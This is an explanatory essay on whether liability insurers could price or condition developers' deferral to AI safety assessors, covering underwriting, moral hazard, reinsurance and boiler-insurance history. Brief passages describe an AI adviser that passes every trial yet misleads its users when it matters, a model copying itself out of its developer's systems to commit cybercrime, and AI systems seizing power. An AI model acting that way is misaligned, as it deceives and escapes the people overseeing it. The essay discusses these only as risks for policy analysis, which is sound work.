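# Insurers as gatekeepers on reliance on AI-generated safety assessments

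## Liability insurance and reliance on AI safety assessments

In liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and agrees to pay damages that its customer comes to owe other people. A manufacturer, for example, buys it to cover claims from people injured by its faulty machines. Because the insurer pays when the customer's precautions fail, it has a reason to check those precautions before selling the policy. Legal scholars have therefore studied insurers as a kind of private regulator, working alongside the state or in its absence.

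An AI safety assessment is a judgment, made wholly or mainly by an AI system, that something is safe enough to build, release or keep running. The thing assessed may be another AI system, a consumer product or a chemical plant. An AI assessor is the system that makes the judgment, and deferral means acting on it without an independent human judgment of the same question. If an assessor's error harms someone, an insurer may have to pay. Insurers could therefore, in principle, charge more for deferral, attach conditions to it, or decline to cover it. No insurer appears to price deferral specifically yet, and it is unclear whether any could do so well.

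A liability insurer has money at stake only where the law could hold its customer liable. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to a group advising on AI policy in California, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the group's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do. A company that expects no liability has no reason to buy cover. They argue that a law requiring it to buy cover doesn't solve the problem either. If gaps in the law, a statutory safe harbour or weak enforcement spare the company from paying, the premium no longer reflects the risk. An insurer also pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace to a particular system, even if the system's safety assessment was bad.

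### One policy from application to claim

Suppose a developer has built a model that gives technical advice. Before release, it has an AI assessor test the model in thousands of conversations, and the assessor reports that the model is safe. The developer releases the model without anyone there forming a separate view of its safety. A maintenance firm then builds the model into an app for technicians. A technician follows the app's advice and opens a valve on a storage tank, and the escaping gas injures a woman walking past the yard. She is a third party because she has no contract with any of these firms, and she sues the developer.

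Some months earlier, the developer had applied for insurance to an underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Underwriters usually begin with a long questionnaire. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* treats this as a way to find out how careful the applicant is. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, underwriters have begun to ask about AI too, seeking evidence of acceptable-use policies, staff training and "human-in-the-loop" protocols, which keep a person involved in what an AI system does. The developer in the example could perhaps have said it had such a protocol, because an employee pressed the button that released the model.

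The questionnaire partly protects the insurer against adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose one developer pays engineers to repeat the assessor's work and another accepts a favourable assessment without checking it. If both face the same premium, the cover is better value for the careless developer, so developers like it are more likely to buy. The insurer ends up covering more of them than it allowed for when it set the premium.

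*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes insurance as a bet on whether an event will happen, with a higher premium for the riskier bet. An insurer that is better than its competitors at telling good risks from bad can undercut them on the good ones. A discount is also evidence that a precaution works, since an insurer loses money by rewarding a useless one. But Baker and Swedloff point out that insurers sometimes recommend precautions without offering a discount, either because checking that customers comply would cost too much or because nobody can calculate what the precaution is worth. An underwriter considering the example developer would have the second problem, because pricing a human second look requires some idea of the assessor's miss rate, the share of real defects that it passes as safe. Experimenters have only begun to measure such rates.

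Once the policy is in force, the policyholder has less reason to take care because the insurer now bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. Say the developer's policy has a deductible of $500,000 and a limit of $10 million. If the injured woman wins $6 million, the developer pays the first $500,000 and the insurer pays the rest. If she wins $25 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the developer pays the other $15 million. A third device, coinsurance, leaves the policyholder a fixed percentage of every loss. The insurer can also write requirements for the policyholder's conduct into the contract, which is the form an enforceable condition on deferral would most likely take. For example, it might require a named engineer to review the evidence and sign before each release, and refuse to pay if the developer skipped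 that step.

Many American businesses hold a commercial general liability policy, a standard form now written mainly by the Insurance Services Office, an industry body. Its central promise, reproduced in Insurance Journal (2016), is that the insurer will pay damages the policyholder legally owes for physical harm to people or property. An exception further down the policy can seem to grant cover for a loss that was never within that promise. Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025) examines how one state's courts apply the form. An accident must have caused the injury, which in Colorado depends on whether the policyholder intended the harm, not just the act that led to it. Distress without physical symptoms does not count as bodily injury, and purely financial losses belong to other policies.

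Exclusions follow the promise and remove certain kinds of loss from cover. Two matter for the example. The standard form excludes injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". An all-clear from the assessor could help the developer here, since it is some evidence that the developer did not expect anyone to get hurt, while a warning that the developer had read and overridden would be evidence that it did. This gives a developer an awkward reason to prefer an assessor that rarely objects. The form also commonly excludes injury that happens away from the policyholder's premises and arises from its products, although a business can pay extra to remove that exclusion. If a court regarded the model as the developer's product, a developer that had not paid extra would have no cover for the woman's injury. Some insurers have recently added exclusions for AI itself.

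The insurer Chubb explains in *What Is Commercial General Liability Insurance* that when a claim arises under a general liability policy, the insurer pays for the legal defence and, if the policyholder loses, the judgment. Because the insurer is paying, it usually controls both the defence and any settlement in consumer and small-business policies. Larger companies often run their own defence but need the insurer's agreement to settle. Insurers also learn about risk from claims. In the example, the insurer's lawyers would want to know what the assessor tested, what it missed and whether any employee had doubts, and the answers could shape the questionnaire sent to the next developer.

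Insurers can have all the tools described above and still leave most of them unused. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is on the whole hopeful about insurers as regulators, and he now works for a start-up in the AI insurance market. Yet he reports that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which lowers the risk of liability but raises the risk of harm. Baker and Swedloff retell a similar episode from insurance for company directors. Two officials at an insurer wrote detailed recommendations for preventing losses and posted them to a customer, who sent them back, not wanting them in its files. The research they draw on also found that prices in that line of business differed little between customers and included no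 discounts for specific precautions.

### Three firms that might hold the policy

The injured woman sued the developer, but she could have sued someone else. Her choice of defendant determines which insurer has a reason to care about the assessment.

The developer's own insurer is closest to the release decision, so it can ask how the developer reached that decision and make cover depend on the answer. The maintenance firm's insurer can ask which models its customer uses and require technicians to confirm any instruction to open a valve, but it probably cannot inspect an assessment carried out inside another company. At most it could refuse to cover the use of models that lack some outside check.

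A third candidate is the firm that sold the assessment, if the developer bought one instead of running its own assessor. Baker and Swedloff observe that accountants, consultants and other advisers pay for bad advice only if someone proves that they were negligent and that the negligence caused the loss. An assessment firm that followed the accepted method and still passed a dangerous model might therefore owe nothing. Insurers, in Baker and Swedloff's phrase, "bond their advice", because they pay for a covered loss whether the advice was good or bad. An insurer that covered the developer relying on the same assessment would pay the woman's damages, up to the policy limit, if the developer were liable. If the aim is for somebody to lose money whenever an assessor is wrong, the developer's insurer is a better candidate than the assessment firm, unless the firm guarantees its verdicts by contract.

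The policies also differ. If the developer sued the vendor to recover what it had paid out, the loss would be financial, and general liability insurance does not cover financial loss from negligent errors. The vendor would need an errors-and-omissions policy, the kind that architects and accountants buy. Any of the three firms may also be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, which gives it less reason to prevent harm or buy insurance.

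### What reinsurers add

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers such as Munich Re or Swiss Re, which take over part of their losses, most often the rare and very large ones. According to the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation's *Beyond the Basics* (2026), a set of slides for American insurance regulators, reinsurance lets the primary insurer sell more coverage with the same capital and keeps its earnings steadier when many losses arrive together. It also gives the insurer access to better models of extreme risk and to extra staff for handling claims after a catastrophe, and it may bring tax advantages. The slides cite an estimate by the broker Aon that reinsurers worldwide held $790 billion of capital at the end of March 2026.

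Reinsurers' main worry about AI is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once. He did not say how large each of the thousand losses would be. At $400 million each, they would total $400 billion, about half of all reinsurance capital by Aon's estimate. That capital also has to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

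The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has given the same warning about flaws in widely used models, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. The warning also applies to AI assessors. If forty developers rely on one AI assessor with a blind spot, the same kind of defect can pass into forty products, and no developer's own claims history would reveal the connection beforehand. Reinsurers are starting to look for such links before they sign. Intelligent Insurer's *Hidden accumulation is reshaping casualty and cyber underwriting* (2026) quotes Joseph Harrison, an exposure manager at the firm Allphins, who says that matching policyholders' names misses a lot in large scenarios because losses spread through connections between companies. A shared assessor is one such connection, and a reinsurer that asked every insurer which assessors its customers used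 would see the concentration sooner than any single insurer could.

### How a refusal can stop an activity

Insurers act as gatekeepers when others require proof of insurance. Governments make drivers carry liability cover, banks make insurance a condition of loans, and corporate customers ask suppliers for a certificate of insurance before signing a contract. None of these parties needs to understand the risk, because each relies on an underwriter to have assessed it.

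The aftermath of the September 2001 terrorist attacks is good evidence that insurers can stop an activity by refusing to cover it. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, by Trout's account, and insurers then quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because bank loans often required the cover, and the federal government had to step in to stabilise the market. But the episode provides little evidence that insurers refuse to cover the right activities. They withdrew because they could not bear or price the risk, and well-protected buildings lost their cover along with badly protected ones.

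*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, claims that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity without insurance is in effect forbidden. That is plausible for the maintenance firm in the example, which has a bank and nervous customers, but less so for the largest technology companies. Google and Microsoft, as Trout notes, already insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they cover. A captive has little independence to refuse its owner a policy. An AI developer with enough money can therefore avoid an outside insurer's scrutiny unless a law or an important customer requires outside insurance.

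### Degrees of reliance

"The developer used AI in its safety assessment" can describe very different arrangements, and an underwriter would need to know which one applied.

At the low end of reliance, the AI writes test questions, runs them and sorts the results, and an engineer reads enough of the material to reach her own conclusion. She doesn't defer to the AI's judgment, but her conclusion may still be wrong if the AI gathered the wrong evidence.

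At a further stage of reliance, the AI makes the judgments and a human checks a sample. Suppose the assessor marks 10,000 conversations as safe and is wrong about ten of them. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has roughly a one in ten chance of reading any of those ten, because each has a 99% chance of escaping the sample and 0.99 to the tenth power is about 0.90. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would have to read about 2,600 and recognise the error when she saw it. Sampling can expose an assessor that is often wrong, but for rare and serious errors it amounts to deferring to the AI on everything the reviewer did not read, even though the developer can truthfully report a human in the loop.

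At the highest level of reliance, an AI assesses safety and the developer acts on its assessment, as the example developer did. A human may still have formal authority to approve the decision, but if the AI works faster than anyone can follow, that approval provides no real check.

*Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out the kinds of argument a developer could give for a system's safety, includes "deference arguments", in which credible AI advisers assert that other AI systems are safe enough. These arguments require that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as the human decision-makers, and that they are trustworthy, meaning that they deliver judgments of that quality whenever they can. According to the paper, the first should be easy to verify by watching the advisers work. The second needs a separate argument, because a capable adviser pursuing a particular outcome could perform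 well in every trial and still mislead its users when it mattered. An insurer would have the same problem with an assessor's track record, which could show that the assessor is capable but not that it is trustworthy.

Safety researchers have also outlined three ways a developer might "pass the buck" to AI altogether. The developer could build a system to finish the remaining safety work, or one that only produces a more capable successor to finish it. It could also build an adviser and ask it whether it should be entrusted with either job. In that case the system would be assessing itself, so an underwriter would have to look elsewhere for independent evidence.

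Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, goes furthest. He defines deferring as letting AI systems do almost all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, humans trust the AI with everything and have no safeguard that would hold if it were working against them. Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a hurry poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better, but that hurried deference is probably the best strategy available to people who can't gain time. He treats trust and control as matters of degree. A developer might defer fully to AI on some tasks while keeping it under control on others, and he expects this task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference does.

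Insurance is easiest to apply in that earlier stage, because a single release decision has a date, an assessor, a record of what humans checked and, if it goes wrong, an identifiable person who can sue. Full deference has few of these features, and the worst outcomes Greenblatt has in mind, such as AI systems seizing power, would leave no working court to hear a claim.

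## Economic theory of when insurance makes firms safer

An insurer's checks encourage a firm to take care, but being covered for losses weakens its incentive to do so (moral hazard). Scholars have long disagreed about which effect is usually stronger.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses a simple model that starts with an ideal firm that knows its risks, has no insurance and pays in full for any harm it causes. This firm adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents, which economists call the efficient level of care. Real firms often take less care because of what Trout calls distortions, such as having too few assets to pay for a disaster. Buying insurance reduces their care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses increase it. Insurance makes a firm safer only if the second effect is larger.

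Suppose a firm's care could be scored, with 100 as the efficient level. Distortions leave an uninsured firm at 60, and moral hazard lowers it to 45 once it buys insurance. If the insurer's efforts then raise it to 70, insurance has made the firm safer, but if they raise it only to 55, insurance has made the firm more dangerous, even though the insurer can truthfully say that its inspections helped. A firm already at 100 could only get worse or stay the same. Trout doesn't estimate any of these quantities. He uses the model to identify the situations in which insurance is most likely to help, and says the model needs more testing against evidence.

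Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in finding that insurance helps. He says in his shorter article that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. Some of his conclusions are also inconvenient for such firms. He sees little scope for insurers to improve safety in small and medium accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, which are the accidents the new AI policies cover.

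### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

The best-studied distortion is judgment-proofness, which arises because nobody can lose more than they own, however much harm they cause. Shavell (1986) analysed it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* using a theoretical model of accidents.

An invented example shows the size of the gap. An AI developer with $1 billion of assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers, and it would be legally liable for all of it. By spending $20 million a year on extra testing, the developer could cut the chance of harm to 0.5%.

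The testing costs $20 million and lowers the expected harm to society from $100 million a year to $50 million. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. Because that saving is less than the cost of the testing, the developer declines to pay for it.

Insurance can change that decision. Assume that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

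| Developer's position | What the testing saves it each year | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| $10 billion of cover, with a premium that reflects the testing | $50 million, because the premium falls from $100 million to $50 million | Yes |
| $2 billion of cover above its own $1 billion, with a premium that reflects the testing | $15 million: $10 million off the premium and $5 million off its own expected loss | No |
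| $10 billion of cover, with the same premium whether it tests or not | Nothing | No |

The amount of cover matters because the developer counts only the harm that it or its insurer would pay for. For the testing to pay for itself, the developer would need at least $3 billion of cover above its own assets. The $2 billion policy still helps, because the developer would spend up to $15 million on a precaution as effective as the testing, three times as much as before.

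In the last row, the insurer can't see whether the developer tests, and the developer is less careful than it would be without insurance. Uninsured, it would have paid $3 million for a cheaper precaution that halved the risk, but with full cover and a fixed premium it won't pay for any precaution. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds more generally that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they can't. One partial remedy, favoured by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is a policy that starts paying only after the firm's own assets are gone, which would keep the developer's $1 billion at stake.

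The developer would not choose to buy the full $10 billion of cover, because it would pay $70 million a year for the cover and the testing, while the risk costs it an expected $10 million a year without insurance. Somebody would have to require it to buy the insurance or to hold more assets, the two options Shavell compares. He warns that either requirement may shut out firms that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

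Economists have noticed an effect in the opposite direction. Precautions are slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because if it does, the money it spent on them would otherwise have gone to its victims. In the example, this is worth about $100,000 a year, or 0.5% of the $20 million. Trout rightly treats the effect as minor for rare disasters.

He also concludes, reversing his earlier view, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem among the leading AI developers. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, though many AI start-ups could not in mid-2025. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since then, which probably strengthens his conclusion. A trillion-dollar harm might make even the largest companies judgment-proof, but $20 billion of insurance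 would cover only 2% of it.

Trout supports the point by asking whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks they would not. This is only an intuition, but it does show that the basic model leaves out other things a developer's managers care about, namely future profits, beating their rivals and keeping the company alive.

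### Races, shared reputations and the winner's curse

Competition can give a firm reason to make its product safer even without liability, because customers may stop buying a product that injures them. Third parties, who are not customers, cannot apply this pressure. Trout therefore expects insurers to improve safety most where a rare catastrophe would harm third parties. His example is a model that copies itself out of the developer's computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes.

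He argues that developers neglect such risks because they are racing for a very large market, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers this year. As evidence, he cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both suggest neglect, although the survey is weak evidence of how much safety research would be efficient.

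Start-ups may be under the most pressure to cut spending on safety. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail either because an accident bankrupts it or because it earns too little. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take even more care than is efficient. If low earnings are the main threat, it cuts spending on safety, and its care can fall below what judgment-proofness alone would predict. A start-up that is burning through investors' money while trying to overtake its rivals is closer to the second case.

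One developer's safety research also helps competitors that didn't pay for it, so each developer does less of it than would be best for the industry. A serious accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did in nuclear power, but the careless company would bear only part of that damage. The prospect of a government rescue can also make developers less careful.

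The winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, a problem known as the winner's curse. Trout sees a similar danger among AI developers, because the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

Suppose five developers are considering whether to release similar systems, each with a true 1% chance of causing a disaster. They estimate the chance at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, which average 1%. If each releases its system only when it thinks the chance is below 0.5%, only the developer with the lowest estimate releases. If disasters were common, that developer would soon learn from its mistake, but a 1% risk can go unnoticed for years. If the estimates came from five AI assessors, the most lenient assessor would in effect make the decision.

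An insurer that has seen many customers underestimate their risks could correct such a mistake. But insurers compete for business, and the one that most underestimates a risk can quote the lowest price. Trout thinks established insurers have learned to guard against this by charging more when they are uncertain. But he also says that insurers entering a new market may underprice their policies to win customers and collect data. AI insurance is a new market, so the safeguard may be weakest there.

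Charging the right premium would not slow the race between developers either. Trout points out that a premium equal to the expected damages leaves an otherwise solvent firm with roughly the same costs and benefits as before. To slow a race, insurers have to do more, such as refuse cover below a minimum standard or pay for research that no single developer would fund. They can insist on a minimum standard because they don't mind which of their customers wins.

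### The case for insurers as regulators

Insurers can influence customers by monitoring what they do, as well as through deductibles, risk-based premiums, conditions of cover and refusal to insure. Cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires, but Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously. They also require some precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users to prove their identity in more than one way. Insurers can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers do through an institute that crash-tests new models.

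The best-known argument that these tools work is in Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which they later condensed into the Cato Institute article on insurance and regulation. They argue that competition rewards insurers for finding cheap precautions. The developer in the earlier example pays a $100 million premium for $10 billion of cover. An insurer that knows about the testing could require it and offer a premium of $65 million. The developer would then pay $85 million, including $20 million for testing, and save $15 million. The insurer would expect only $50 million in claims, so its expected profit would also rise by $15 million.

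Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers have an advantage over government agencies because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an agency that demands a useless precaution does not. Insurers can also give firms a choice where a regulation would impose a single rule. If a precaution earns a discount of $50 million, firms that can adopt it for less will do so, and a firm that would have to spend $80 million can pay the higher premium instead. In this respect the premium resembles a tax equal to the harm an activity is likely to do to others.

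Insurers may also encourage precautions that benefit many people. Car owners can fit Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen vehicle. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. The owner has no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars in the area does. Insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting one.

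For AI, the weak point in this argument is the premise that insurers know more than their customers about what reduces risk. That is plausible for house fires and car crashes, where insurers have seen many claims. But Trout accepts that AI companies have nearly all the relevant expertise on advanced AI.

### Damage control and free riders

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that much of what insurers do merely limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. They call this damage control, and think enthusiasts wrongly count it as regulation. On the earlier scores, an insurer that raises a customer from 45 to 55 has only limited the damage, because the customer would have scored 60 without insurance. To count as regulation, the insurer's efforts would have to raise the score above 60.

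Abraham and Schwarcz apply the same reasoning to deductibles. As Trout reports their view, a deductible is part of the loss that the customer has not insured, so the insurer deserves no credit for the care it produces. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size would suggest. He may be right, but that would still only bring a customer closer to the care it took without insurance. Trout's model uses the test that Abraham and Schwarcz insist on, and they disagree mainly about how often insurers pass it.

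Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition can weaken insurers' incentive to make firms safer. Suppose the developer's insurer had spent $30 million on research to discover the testing method. By charging $65 million a year against expected claims of $50 million, it would recover the money in two years. But once the developer has adopted the method, a rival that did no research can offer the same cover for $51 million. The first insurer then loses its customer before recovering the cost of its research. Insurers that expect this will spend less on research.

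Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument therefore works better for precautions that insurers already know about than for those still to be discovered. Most precautions against the failure of AI assessors have yet to be discovered.

Trout argues that whether insurers will try to make their customers safer depends on who the customer is, what the risk is, what kind of insurer covers it and how insurers compete. AI developers look promising on the first count. Insurers rarely do much to influence households because there are so many of them, each paying a small premium. A large company can supply detailed records and pays enough to justify an inspection. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more than their share of attention.

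The nature of the risk is less encouraging, because AI changes quickly and past claims may be a poor guide to new systems. Some harms also appear years after the mistake that caused them, when the insured firm may have closed and the underwriter may have changed jobs. Insurers can still cope with a new risk if they have considered it beforehand. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, whereas property insurers that had not recognised their exposure suffered substantial losses. Insurers that never ask about AI assessors could likewise be overlooking their exposure.

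Specialist and mutual insurers tend to be the best at preventing losses, and Trout says that even the sceptics accept this for specialists. A specialist can afford to employ engineers who understand one industry. A mutual's customers own it, so they benefit directly when it prevents losses and have reason to watch one another. Competition can push an insurer to understand its customers better, but it also allows the free-riding that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. An insurer with no rivals keeps more of the benefit from its research. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout proposes compulsory cover from a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual.

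Even an insurer that can't observe care may do some good by discouraging risky activities. Suppose the developer's premium for full cover is fixed at $100 million, and the system earns $80 million a year before accident costs. Without insurance, the developer would run the system because its own expected loss is only $10 million. With compulsory insurance, it would shut the system down, which is better than running it untested and causing $100 million of expected harm. The best outcome would be to run it with the testing, at a total cost of $70 million, but the developer would lose money doing so because testing wouldn't lower its premium. Trout offers a version of this argument in reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can price the risks of individual AI companies.

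### Choosing an AI assessor as a form of care

In theory, whether insurance makes firms safer depends largely on whether the insurer can observe how much care they take. A developer that defers to an AI assessor can easily show its insurer which assessor and version it used, how many tests the assessor ran and who approved the release. It is harder to show that the approver thought independently about whether the system was safe. Signing takes a few seconds, so an insurer that gives a discount for signatures will get them whether or not the approvers have thought independently about safety.

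The assessor's miss rate is even harder to observe, but the developer may know no more about it than the insurer does. This differs from ordinary moral hazard, in which customers know how careful they have been and the insurer does not. An insurer could even know more than its customers if it covered many users of the same assessor and compared their claims. It could also test the assessor by giving it systems with known defects. Trout notes that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant. But the result might not hold for the assessor's next version, so the insurer would have to keep repeating the test.

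The effect of deferral on a firm's care depends on what the assessor replaced, so an insurer needs to know what that was. A small firm that could never afford a team of safety engineers may become safer by using a good assessor, even if nobody checks its conclusions. But a large developer may become more dangerous if it dismisses its engineers and relies on the same assessor.

Checking every release would be expensive. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method that insurers already use. The insurer accepts what customers write on their applications and investigates only those that later make a claim. If it finds an important false statement, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. A developer that had promised an independent human review would have to produce the records if it made a claim.

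That threat works poorly on a judgment-proof firm. Suppose the example developer falsely says that it does the $20 million of testing. It pays the lower premium of $50 million and keeps its 1% chance of disaster. Even if the insurer always uncovers the lie and refuses the claim, the developer can lose only its $1 billion, which adds $10 million a year in expected losses. Lying costs it $60 million in total, and honest testing costs $70 million. Unless the law punishes the lie in some other way, the developer does better by lying, and insurance would not compensate the victims of a disaster. For large risks, an insurer would have to verify the review before the release.

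Whether competition would reward that work depends partly on what the insurer finds. If it finds that an assessor is unreliable, it can avoid losses by refusing to cover developers that depend on that assessor, but those developers may carry on as before with another insurer. If it finds that an assessor is good and offers a discount for using it, rivals can see the discount and copy it without doing any tests.

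It is harder to get an insurer to pay for repairing a bad assessor, because some of the savings may go to other insurers. Suppose forty developers use the same assessor, and an insurer could find a flaw for $2 million and persuade the vendor to fix it. The repair would save $300,000 in expected claims for each developer, or $12 million altogether. An insurer that covers all forty would pay for the search, but one that covers only four would save just $1.2 million and would not. The same reasoning favours Lojack discounts and gives some support to Trout's preference for a single specialist insurer.

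But a monopoly insurer may have a reason not to discourage developers from deferring to AI assessors. Developers are often liable only if they were negligent, and courts often judge negligence against normal practice in the industry. If most developers defer to AI assessors, one that does so may not look negligent, and its insurer may have nothing to pay. Trout points out that a monopoly insurer could then oppose higher safety standards, because they would expose its other customers to more claims. He favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The insurer would then have to pay for harm that resulted from relying on a wrong assessment, even if most developers relied on AI assessors.

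## Boiler inspection and fire codes as historical cases

Boiler insurers sent engineers to climb inside the equipment, so they could judge unusually well how careful their customers were. Fire insurers went further and helped write the rules for buildings and electrical goods. People who want insurers to supervise AI often cite both histories. Boiler explosions and electrical fires became less common, but better materials and new laws arrived during the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the insurers caused.

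### Britain's boilers and the Manchester association

Eighteenth-century steam boilers rarely worked above ten pounds of pressure per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, engineers began to use more than thirty pounds, often in boilers too weak to hold it. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

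Recorded boiler explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Better records and wider use of steam explain part of the increase. But deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869, so steam power was probably becoming more dangerous per unit of horsepower.

The danger to any one owner was still small. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers. With about 48 recorded explosions a year, a typical boiler's chance of exploding in any year was roughly between one in 4,000 and one in 2,000. An owner could neglect a boiler for a whole career without finding out that it was dangerous.

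William Fairbairn, an engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, wanted manufacturers to share the cost of regular inspections. In January 1855 he and other Manchester steam users founded the body later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association. It invited 635 firms and enrolled 271. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector examined the boiler and wrote a report for the owner, who could ignore it. The association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected exploded. Fairbairn hoped to prevent explosions, but he also said he wanted to remove any pretext for government inspection.

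Some owners did not join because the association offered no insurance. In 1859 a commercial rival, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, opened in Manchester and sold inspection and insurance together. Grace's Guide's *Manchester Boiler Association* records that Robert Longridge, the association's chief inspector, left in 1858. By 1871 he was writing annual reports for a boiler insurer.

The association's committee objected that insurance would cause more accidents by encouraging carelessness, which it believed deserved punishment. Economists would now call this problem moral hazard. But insurers took so much of the association's business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip regards as effectively insurance.

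Boiler owners may have valued the inspection more than the insurance payout. Many insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get an engineer's visit cheaply. But with only £100 at risk, insurers sometimes decided the visit wasn't worth making. This is some of the best evidence in the British case that the insurer's own stake matters, since the same companies, selling the same service, skipped inspections when they had little to lose.

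Boiler insurers also had little power over customers who ignored them. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the committee in 1870 that his firm could not condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who kept running boilers after the company had stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. Many customers also disliked stopping production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to either drop the policy or examine only the outside.

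In 1870, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, at most a fifth of the total. The inspected boilers had good safety records, but a witness suggested that the firms paying for inspection were those that already looked after their equipment. This is the reverse of adverse selection, and it makes the good records hard to interpret. A fair test would compare inspected and uninspected boilers of similar age, design and use. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never brought explosions under control because it was voluntary.

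Most of the people who died were workers or neighbours, and the law gave them little help. An injured worker usually lost in court if a fellow employee had caused the accident, and few could afford to sue. A boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much" except the people the explosion hurt. Insurers therefore had little reason to prevent injuries. Weil and Arnold see the same weakness in insurance for AI companies.

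The private inspectors also helped to keep the state out of boiler inspection. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for government inspection but withdrew it, probably under pressure from the inspection companies. The committee that examined the question over the next two years recommended against any compulsory inspection, and its chairman sat on the governing committee of the Manchester association. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion. Bartrip thinks that the Manchester scheme almost certainly delayed government action. If so, its benefits to members have to be weighed against that delay, which left at least four-fifths of boilers uninspected.

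Yet explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to an average of 38 a year in 1881–85, while the use of boilers grew rapidly. Bartrip offers several explanations but does not estimate how much each contributed. From 1865, makers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger under tension. Drilled holes and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Managers and workers may have become more careful, and better medical care may have saved some of the injured. An act of 1880 also made employers liable for more injuries to their workers. Bartrip also lists private inspection, but given its limited coverage, it is unlikely to have contributed the most.

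### Hartford's inspectors

Boiler explosions occurred almost every four days in the United States during the 1850s, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. The company was founded in 1866, a year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat Sultana and killed more than 1,800 people. Several of its founders had belonged to a scientific club in Hartford, Connecticut, whose members thought insurance would give owners an incentive to inspect their boilers and would guarantee the quality of the inspections. *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, by HSB's present owner, Munich Re, says the founders put preventing losses ahead of the insurance itself.

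Hartford's early prices ranged from 1% to 1.5% of the amount insured, depending on boiler pressure, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916). A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover would have paid $40 a year at eighty pounds of pressure.

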